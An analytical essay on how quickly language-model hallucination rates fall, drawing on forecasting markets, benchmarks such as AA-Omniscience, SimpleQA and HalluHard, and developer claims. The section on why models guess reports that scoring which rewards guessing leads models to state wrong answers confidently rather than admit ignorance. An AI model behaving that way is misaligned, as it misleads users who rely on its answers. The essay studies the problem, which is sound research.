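After SimpleQA came out, a commenter proposed a threshold of roughly 3% incorrect answers on it, with more than half the questions attempted. This is the best criterion in the discussion because it uses a public benchmark and sets a minimum attempt rate. But it can't represent a hundredfold fall on SimpleQA itself, since even if GPT-4 had got every question wrong, reaching 3% would be a reduction by a factor of only 33. The commenter reasoned that the questions were chosen to trip up GPT-4, so 3% on them would presumably mean a much lower rate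 in everyday use.

A model may already have met this threshold in 2025. GPT-5 Thinking with web search failed to answer 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, including abstentions. If it abstained on at least 2% of the questions, it answered fewer than 3% incorrectly. Four months after the model's release, the price for 2028 was still 45%, so traders can't have been treating the proposed threshold as the rule.

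### Does a product with search count?

GPT-5's SimpleQA result would count only if the question allows web search. One trader thought a product like ChatGPT could make hallucinations rare by combining a model with search, but that the "raw" model would always be prone to them. He wanted a precise definition before betting seriously. AdamK replied that people may not be able to use the raw model at all, and that developers will train models to look up and cite sources because that is how people will use them.

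The creator sided with AdamK. Under the Manifold description in place since May 2025, he will judge the full product, including search, knowledge bases and citations. This should have made a yes considerably easier, because OpenAI's charts for long answers show much lower hallucination rates with browsing. But the price only rose from 49% in April to 50% in May. Some traders may have already assumed that search would count, and at least one had earlier bought yes because models can retrieve documents.

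Carlini also allows internet access in his definition of an AI system. The creator of AI honesty #1 is a little stricter. When someone asked about a model that avoids hallucination by repeating only what its retrieved documents support, the creator said it would count only if it was also state of the art, not just good at avoiding hallucinations. This requirement works like the accuracy floor in the opening question.

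Judging the product makes sense if the question is what users will experience, but less sense if it is whether models are getting better at separating what they know from what they don't, because a search tool can supply missing facts without improving that ability. The opening question is about that ability, since AA-Omniscience is closed-book. The traders' 40% therefore includes ways of succeeding that wouldn't lower the AA-Omniscience rate.

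### Forecasts of other AI benchmarks

Forecasters have a better record on AI benchmarks with numerical scores, though they have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

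Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they had much less evidence of rapid progress than later forecasters.

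Forecasts in a later survey were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the best scores at the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and found most respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity, and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming.

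Those comparisons are in points, but a forecaster of hallucination rates wants to know how many times less often models fail. The table below therefore subtracts each score from 100% to get a failure rate. It leaves out RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages.

| Benchmark | Failure rate at time of forecast | Median forecast | Actual rate | Predicted factor | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
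| SWE-bench Verified | 45% | 12% | 19.1% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Cybench | 65% | 38% | 18% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 75.5% | 40% | 27.4% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 98% | 60% | 59.3% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A forecast can be close on a benchmark score but far off on the factor by which the error rate falls. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters missed the score by only 7 points, but they expected the error rate to fall by a factor of 3.8 and it fell by a factor of 2.4. On Cybench, the actual factor was about twice what they expected. A panel that is "mostly right" about scores could therefore be badly wrong about whether a rate will fall fivefold.

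None of the four failure rates fell fivefold during a year of fast progress. The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, and o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified had already cut the failure rate to 28.3%. Measured from that level, the failure rate fell by a factor of only 1.5 in 2025.

Several respondents gave little weight to past trends when forecasting Cybench scores, a mistake forecasters could make on any benchmark, including one for hallucination. Some also expected developers to keep quiet about high scores, because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. That reason wouldn't apply to hallucination, because developers have an incentive to publicize low rates, and Artificial Analysis publishes its AA-Omniscience results whether or not developers like them.

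Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined the ranges readers gave when he asked them to be 90% sure that each range contained the true figure. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, among people who expected a lot from AI and people who expected little.

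### Why the records differ

Suleyman, Altman, Habib and (if Marcus is right) Hoffman expected too much progress on hallucination, while the panels, forecasting other benchmarks, either expected too little progress or were roughly right. The difference could be because hallucination is harder to reduce, because "solved" is a very strict target, or because company founders are more optimistic than panels of forecasters.

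There is good evidence that accuracy depends on who is forecasting. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by jessicata on the forum LessWrong, found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, including on subjects other than hallucination. One person on X expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best model got 37.2%. Because the target was numerical, a strict definition of "solved" can't explain the miss. As jessicata notes, her sample isn't representative, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress.

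The founders and Manifold's traders differed in the same way on hallucination itself, with the traders giving a fix by the end of 2025 only a 5% chance. The comparison is a little unfair to Suleyman and Altman, who spoke two years before that estimate and had far less evidence, so a market probability from 2023 would be a better test.

The strictness of the target also matters. A drop from 20% to 2% would count as a tenfold fall, but it would not fulfill Hoffman's reported promise that hallucinations would go away. The traders evidently saw this difference, since they put the chance of a fix within three years at less than half even though GPT-5 with search was at or near the threshold that a commenter had proposed for a fix.

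We can't tell from these records whether hallucination is also a harder subject, because neither panel's reported AI questions included a hallucination rate. It may behave differently, since the benchmarks in the two surveys reward correct answers, and models can give more of those without giving fewer false ones. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor. The panels' excessive caution about exam scores is therefore not reason enough alone to raise the probability of a fivefold fall in hallucination rates.

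None of these predictions and questions combines a baseline rate, a reduction factor and a deadline, so they are only proxies for the opening question. The 2028 question is the closest, if its creator sticks to the numbers in his comments. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so models have almost 70 months to cut its rate by a factor of 20 or 100. At a constant pace, that is a factor of 1.8 or 2.5 every 14 months. The opening question requires a factor of 5 in 14 months, and the traders gave this slower pace only a 40% chance, even with search allowed.

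## How far hallucination rates have fallen in a year

The opening question requires a fivefold fall in 14 months. Over ten months, the hallucination rate on version 1 of AA-Omniscience either fell by a factor of 26 or rose by 50%, depending on which models a forecaster follows.

| Model followed | November 2025 | 16 September 2026 | Reduction factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate on the list | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | 26 | 2.1 months |
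| Lowest rate, leaving out MiniCPM5-1B | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 12% (G9v3-3B) | 2.2 | 9 months |
| Most accurate model | 64% (Grok 4) | 73% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.9 | None (rate rose) |
| Anthropic's most accurate model | 48% (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 73% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.7 | None (rate rose) |

All the rates are AA-Omniscience rates.

### The lowest rate on the list

Excluding MiniCPM5-1B, which declined to answer almost everything, the lowest rate fell quite steadily, from 26% in November 2025 to 25% on 4 March 2026. By 24 April, Jackson and colleagues listed 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 17% for a second version of it. The halving time from November to April was 8.6 months, close to the 9 months for the whole period to September.

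That steadiness is misleading, because unrelated models held the record at different times. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates. In April, models from xAI and Xiaomi had the three lowest, and in September none of the three lowest came from Anthropic, xAI or Xiaomi.

The record holders also fell short of the 45% accuracy floor in the opening question. Grok 4.20 was not among the top three by net score in April, when third place was 20, so its net score was at most 20. With a 17% hallucination rate, its accuracy was therefore at most about 32%. G9v3-3B's name suggests it has three billion parameters, and in the March data no model labelled with four billion or fewer answered more than 13% of the questions correctly.

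### A full year, dated by release

Artificial Analysis replaced version 1 after about eleven months, so no two of its published lists are a year apart. But the data that Jackson and colleagues published on 4 March 2026 include many models from 2024 and early 2025. The models' release dates allow a comparison, on the same questions, between the best models as of 4 March 2025 and the best a year later.

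The comparison is reasonably fair to the older models. According to Jackson and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the questions have answers that first became public in 2025, so an early training cutoff puts a model at little disadvantage.

| Minimum accuracy | Lowest rate among models released by 4 March 2025 | Lowest rate on 4 March 2026 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% (Grok 3 mini) | 24.7% (Claude 4.5 Haiku, no reasoning) | 1.0 |
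| 20% | 38.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning) | 28.5% (Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning) | 1.4 |
| 30% | 69.3% (OpenAI's o1) | 46.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 1.5 |
| 45% | No model qualified | 49.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | None |

The fastest of these falls would halve the hallucination rate in about 20 months. The true factors may be even smaller, because the March data leave out some older models. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, which Jackson and colleagues had singled out for its low hallucination rate.

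The 45% floor has no one-year factor because no listed model reached it until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That model's rate was 91% in the March data. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of it, had a rate of 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, had a rate of 50%. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 1.8 by February if measured from the first qualifying model, but only 1.2 if measured from the second. When models have only just begun to reach a floor, moving the baseline date by a few days can change the factor this much.

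Later copies of the page don't list every model, but the net scores still limit how low the rate can be. If F is the minimum accuracy and N is a model's net score (both as fractions), a model that meets the floor has a rate of at least

(F − N) / (1 − F).

In April, the highest net score after Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 26, so any other model with 45% accuracy had a hallucination rate of at least (0.45 − 0.26) / 0.55, or about 35%. The lowest qualifying rate had therefore fallen by a factor of at most about 1.5 since March. In September, the highest net score was 44, so the lowest possible rate under the complete question's 59% accuracy floor was about 37%.

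### The most accurate models

This rate did not clearly fall among the most accurate models. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in accuracy that month with a rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 took the lead with 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, which implies a rate of 86%. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that the model had difficulty separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Fable 5.1 then brought the rate down to 73%, still above Grok 4's.

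The share of all questions answered wrongly is a better measure. It was 39% for Grok 4, about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 37% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Fable 5.1. It fell by a factor of 1.6 in ten months, with a halving time of about 14 months, and nearly all of the fall came after April.

### One developer's successive models

A forecaster can also follow one company's leading models. The table compares the models that six developers offered on 4 March 2025 with those they offered a year later. It uses general models with reasoning where the March data include them.

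| Developer | Leading model in March 2025 | Leading model in March 2026 | Factor, AA-Omniscience rate | Factor, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, 69% | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), 80% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39% | Claude Opus 4.6 (max), 61% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 87% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 50% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 3, 85% | Grok 4, 64% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
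| DeepSeek | R1, 90% | V3.2, 82% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral | Large 2, 68% | Large 3, 84% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Three developers' rates fell and three rose, and the median factor is about 1. Anthropic's result depends partly on comparing a Sonnet model with a larger Opus model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose only from 39% to 46%. Both Sonnet models gave wrong answers to 27.7% of all questions, although accuracy rose from 28% to 40%.

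Yearly comparisons hide large swings. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 87%, GPT-5 had 82% and GPT-5.1 had 51%. The rate fell by a factor of 1.6 in the three months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which is a halving time of 4.4 months. A month later, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting was back at 80%. The Decoder's article doesn't show this swing, because it gave GPT-5.1 a rate of 81%, which is GPT-5's figure.

At the Chinese developer Z AI, the hallucination rate fell from 90% with GLM-4.7 to 34% with GLM-5 in about two months, a factor of 2.7, while accuracy fell from 29% to 27%. At MiniMax, also Chinese, the hallucination rate rose from 67% with M2.1 to 89% with M2.5. A halving time calculated from two neighbouring releases is therefore almost useless for predicting the next year.

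The largest one-year fall by a single developer is xAI's. Its leading model in April 2025 was Grok 3, with a hallucination rate of 85%, and a year later it had Grok 4.20, at 17%. That is a fall by a factor of 5.0, or between 4.8 and 5.1 allowing for rounding. Grok 4.20 answered between 11% and 17% of all questions wrongly, compared with 61% for Grok 3, so the factor by that measure is between about 3.5 and 5.4. But Grok 4.20's accuracy was at least nine points below the 41% of Grok 4, the model in between, so some of the fall came at the expense of correct answers.

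### A fall across two versions

The fall most like the one in the opening question was measured from a rate on version 1 to a rate on version 1.1. In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate among models with at least 45% accuracy, at 60%. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, which is lower by a factor of 5.4 after about eleven months. Google's models improved by a factor of about 8, from Gemini 3 Pro's 91% to the same 11%.

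The questions changed, so neither number is a valid reduction factor. Correcting faulty reference answers could explain part of the fall. If 3% of the reference answers to the questions Carbon attempts were wrong in version 1 and version 1.1 fixed them all, Carbon's rate on the old version would have been about 15%, and the factor from Opus 4.5 would be 4.0 instead of 5.4. The firm could settle this by publishing version 1.1 rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

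Some of the progress is visible within version 1.1 alone. Apart from Carbon, the highest net score on the November list is 48, so any other model with at least 59% accuracy must have a rate of about 26% or more. Carbon's rate is lower by a factor of at least 2.3. A single release evidently more than halved the lowest rate at that level of accuracy, a drop that no calculation from the March data would have predicted.

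### Other benchmarks

The other benchmarks offer shorter or less regular series.

| Benchmark and rate | Start | End | Months | Reduction factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's old articles, summaries with a hallucination | GPT-4, 1.8% (November 2023) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.7% (February 2025) | 15 | 2.6 | 11 months |
| HalluHard without search, claims that fail | GPT-5 Thinking, 64.8% (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 53.8% (December 2025) | 4 | 1.2 | 15 months |
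| SimpleQA without search, wrong share of all questions | o4-mini, 75% (April 2025) | GPT-5-thinking-mini, 26% (August 2025) | 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 months |
| PersonQA, wrong share of all questions | o1, 16% (December 2024) | o3, 33% (April 2025) | 4 | 0.5 | None (rate rose) |

The table uses each model's release date, except for GPT-4, which is dated to Vectara's first leaderboard. Vectara gave GPT-4 a rate of 3.0% at that time, which would make the factor 4.3. In August 2024 it switched to a newer detection model, and GPT-4's rate on the same articles dropped to 1.8%. The new detection model, not better summaries, therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 is based on about 18 errors at the start and 7 at the end, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 6. Results on the larger set of articles began at 3.3% in November 2025 and can't be joined to this series.

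OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 26%. At that pace, the rate would fall by a factor of about 24 in a year, but it can't keep falling in the same way, because the drop came from declining to answer more questions. Abstentions rose from 1% to 52%, while accuracy went from 24% to 22%. Among the questions the models did answer, the share they got wrong fell only from 76% to 54%, a factor of 1.4.

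Hallucination rates can rise from one generation of models to the next. On PersonQA, OpenAI's private benchmark, the system card for o3 and o4-mini reported rates of 33% and 48%, compared with 16% for o1, even though o3 was more accurate than o1 (59% against 47%). AA-Omniscience shows a proportionally smaller rise, from 69% for o1 to 87% for o3, so the increase wasn't limited to OpenAI's own questions.

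### What developers claim

Developers' announcements suggest much faster progress than the public benchmarks do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed that the model's responses in thinking mode were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error on prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, with web search switched on. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Search and 35% lower on FACTS Parametric, which tests what a model knows without search.

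| Models compared | Developer's measure | Claimed factor | AA-Omniscience factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Responses with an error, with search | 5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Errors on FACTS Search | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Errors on FACTS Parametric | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | False claims on high-stakes prompts | 2.1 | Not available |

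The claims and the AA-Omniscience factors can both be right. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search, and an "error" on FACTS may be any question that the model failed to answer correctly. On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a factor of 1.4, close to the 1.5 claimed for FACTS Parametric.

More recently, the hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reportedly fell from 53.6% to 16.7%, which would be a factor of 3.2. A forecaster can't include this figure in a base rate without knowing the test, the comparison model and the dates.

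Forecasters can multiply such factors only if each comparison starts with the model, prompts and rate that the last one ended with. GPT-5's factor of 5 and GPT-5.5 Instant's 2.1 would give a fall of more than tenfold between April 2025 and May 2026, but they don't meet this condition. The first comparison ends with GPT-5 Thinking, while the second starts with GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model. The first also counts whole responses to typical prompts, while the second counts single claims on medicine, law and finance.

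Even on one benchmark, multiplying the announced gains overstates the improvement if companies don't announce when the rate rises. From o3 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by successive factors of 1.06 (GPT-5), 1.60 (GPT-5.1), 0.64 (GPT-5.2), 0.92 (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 1.01 (GPT-5.5), where a factor below 1 means the rate rose. Their product is 1.01, so the rate was almost unchanged after a year of releases. Multiplying only the factors above 1 gives 1.7.

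Tests built from users' complaints are also biased in favor of new models. Suppose a company collects 1,000 conversations in which its old model made an error, and the old model would repeat the error in only 700 of them if asked again. An equally good new model that makes its errors in different places might fail on 500. The new model will look better whether the company compares those 500 errors with the original 1,000 or with the 700 from a second run of the old model.

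### How many one-year windows reached 2, 5 and 10

Only version 1 of AA-Omniscience has enough dated models for a count. Each window below ends on 4 March, 24 April or 16 September 2026 and starts exactly a year earlier, with whichever model held the position then. The windows include every case above where both rates are available or can be worked out.

| What the window follows | Factors | Windows | At least 2 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
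|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate on the list | 1.0, 1.5, 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest rate with at least 20% or 30% accuracy | 1.4, 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most accurate model | 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One developer's leading model | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 1.8, 5.0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The only tenfold fall depends on MiniCPM5-1B, and without that model the rate in that window would have fallen by a factor of 2.1. The only other fall of at least fivefold is xAI's, and its unrounded factor could be just below 5. No one-year window tracks the lowest rate among models with at least 45% accuracy, because no model reached that accuracy before November 2025 and the benchmark changed less than a year later.

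The 18 windows contain far less information than 18 independent trials. They share one set of questions, and most overlap by at least six months. Grok 3 mini is the starting point for all three windows in the top row, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the end point for two of Google's. The September windows also use the grader that Artificial Analysis introduced in August.

Counting developers instead of windows leaves six histories, of which one reached a factor of 5. Even if the six were independent, that result would be compatible with a true frequency anywhere from under 1% to 64%, and they aren't fully independent, because developers adopt each other's methods. The count is good evidence that a fivefold fall is not the normal result of a year's work, but it isn't enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 30% chance. It also leaves out Gemini 4 Carbon, whose fall in hallucination rate across the two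 versions would be the most relevant case.

### Older error rates

Two older data series show how fast error rates fell in other areas of AI, but neither involves language models making up facts.

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses. The winners' error rates from 2010 to 2017 were 28.2%, 25.8%, 16.4%, 11.7%, 6.7%, 3.6%, 3.0% and 2.3%. The rate fell by a factor of about 12 in seven years, halving every 23 months on average. It never halved within a single year, although the period includes deep learning's breakthrough in 2012. The fastest fivefold fall took four years.

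Speech recognition improved more slowly in its later stages. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, IBM reported that its system got 8.0% of the words wrong in 2015. Microsoft reported 5.1% in August 2017, a fall by a factor of 1.6 in a little over two years. By then the systems' error rates were close to those of professional transcribers, and there was little room left to improve.

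In both tests the program had to answer every time, so it could make fewer errors only by getting more answers right. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of questions that the most accurate model doesn't answer correctly. That share fell from 61% in November 2025 to 33% in September 2026, a factor of 1.8 in ten months, which is about as fast as ImageNet's error rate fell in its best year. A hallucination rate can fall faster because a model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA.

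## What makes the rates fall and what holds them up

The four main ways to lower a hallucination rate are to have the model decline to answer, give it more knowledge, let it search for documents, or have it reason before it answers. Developers can apply some of these to an existing model within weeks, while others require a new model. Search can't help on a closed-book test such as AA-Omniscience.

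### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers change how the model responds, often by rewarding responses that people or automatic graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations arise in pretraining and survive post-training because most tests reward guessing. In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

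Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than one with the same knowledge that sometimes admits ignorance. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

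They propose to put a penalty into the instructions of these mainstream tests, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh dozens that reward guessing. A wrong answer would cost t / (1 − t) points. With k = t / (1 − t), the earlier rule that answering pays only when q > k / (1 + k) becomes simply q > t, so the test can tell the model exactly how confident it should be before it answers. (For t = 75%, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

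The table shows how such thresholds would affect an imaginary model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100% and whose answers are right exactly as often as its confidence implies.

| Answers only above | Penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined | AA-Omniscience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 3 | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% | 4% |
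| 90% | 9 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 75% cuts the hallucination rate fivefold without adding any knowledge, but the model also stops giving 42% of its right answers. Real models probably have very high confidence in some answers and very low confidence in others, so they would lose fewer right answers for the same reduction.

Declining to answer more often lost few right answers in the SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues use as their example. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones. If the two models would be about equally accurate when answering every question, only about 4% of the answers that the newer model withheld would have been right. o4-mini still ranks first on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini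 scores −4, both below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

### How quickly abstention can change

Abstention can change quickly because developers can train it into a model after pretraining. GPT-5-thinking-mini was released only four months after o4-mini. Improvements can disappear just as quickly, as happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience.

Developers also differ, at any given time, in how readily they let their models guess. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the blogger karozieminski contrasted its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 86% with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also led the test in accuracy, so its high hallucination rate came from guessing when it could have declined to answer.

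Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models usually recognised the invented items and declined to answer, but they tended to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items leave traces in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that declining a question in Māori is easier for a model that knows none of the language than for one that knows a little and has to judge how far to trust itself.

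### More knowledge

Developers can also reduce hallucination by training larger models on more text, so that the models learn more of the answers and guess less. On HalluHard, the rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, a factor of only 1.2 from the smallest to the largest. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.3.

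These gains are slow and expensive because a new pretraining run usually takes months and a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. Extra training text also brings in increasingly rare facts, and rare facts drive hallucination, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). On AA-Omniscience, added knowledge can even raise the hallucination rate, because each new right answer shrinks the denominator.

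Models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model must say whether a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. It may answer Einstein, because its training text links him so strongly to the theory that the "not" has little effect.

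Across 2,925 such questions, eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. Many of the errors came from models that had answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use, but the results show that adding facts to a model won't remove every error. The wide range also suggests better training can remove most errors of this kind.

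### Search and documents

A model with a search tool can look up information it lacks and base its answer on the pages it finds. Fan and colleagues tested two models on HalluHard with and without search.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
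| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the cited source was wrong and how often it didn't support the claim. With search, Opus 4.5's wrong citations fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, a factor of 5.5, and its unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a factor of 2.8. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, wrong citations fell by a factor of 4.4 and unsupported content by a factor of 1.4.

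Search therefore cuts wrong citations by a larger factor than it cuts unsupported content, but not by more percentage points. For Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell 54 points and wrong citations fell 32. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, both fell by about 22 points.

Part of the remaining problem is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, and GPT-5.2 Thinking cited more papers that it couldn't read in full. A better browsing tool might fix the PDF problem within months, without any change to the model.

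In two cells of the table, search seems to have raised the hallucination rate. Opus 4.5's rate in coding rose by 3.3 points, only about 1.3 times the standard error with 600 answers in each test. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on legal questions rose by 2.1 points, about 1.2 times the standard error even if all of the roughly 1,500 claims were independent. Both results are compatible with search having no effect. They also don't show that newer models gain less from search, because the two models came out within weeks of each other and each improved a lot with search elsewhere in the table.

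Google's FACTS benchmark tests models without search in one part and with search in another. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% accuracy without search and 83.8% with it, while Claude Opus 4.5 gets 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the differences don't isolate the effect of search. But the gap between the two models shrinks from 46 points to 11, which suggests that what a model has memorised matters much less once it can look things up.

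Developers can add search to an existing model almost immediately, though this makes answers slower and more expensive. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that scores only accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Errors about a supplied document should be easier to remove. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no clear statistical reason why these errors must occur, since a system that can check a summary against its source can discard inaccurate summaries.

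### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps prevent errors that come from answering too quickly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word letter by letter and correctly counts one. The task is hard without that step because models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K.

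Reasoning may also help a model recognize when it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests this as a possible reason that its reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2 on short questions but the opposite in DeepSeek's models, so the effect depends on how a developer trains the reasoning.

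Reasoning brought only small average gains on HalluHard. It lowered the rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, a factor of 1.1 each time. DeepSeek's rate was about 76% with or without reasoning. More reasoning effort didn't reliably lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

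More reasoning tends to produce more detailed answers, which can cancel the benefit because each added claim may be wrong. In Fan and colleagues' sample of up to five claims per answer, Opus 4.5 made 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. Its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of false claims rose from about 547 to 651.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's o3, whose hallucination rate on PersonQA was twice that of o1. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause. Based on Kalai and colleagues' argument, one possible cause is that OpenAI rewarded o3 for right answers without penalizing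 wrong ones enough, but no published experiment on o3 tests this.

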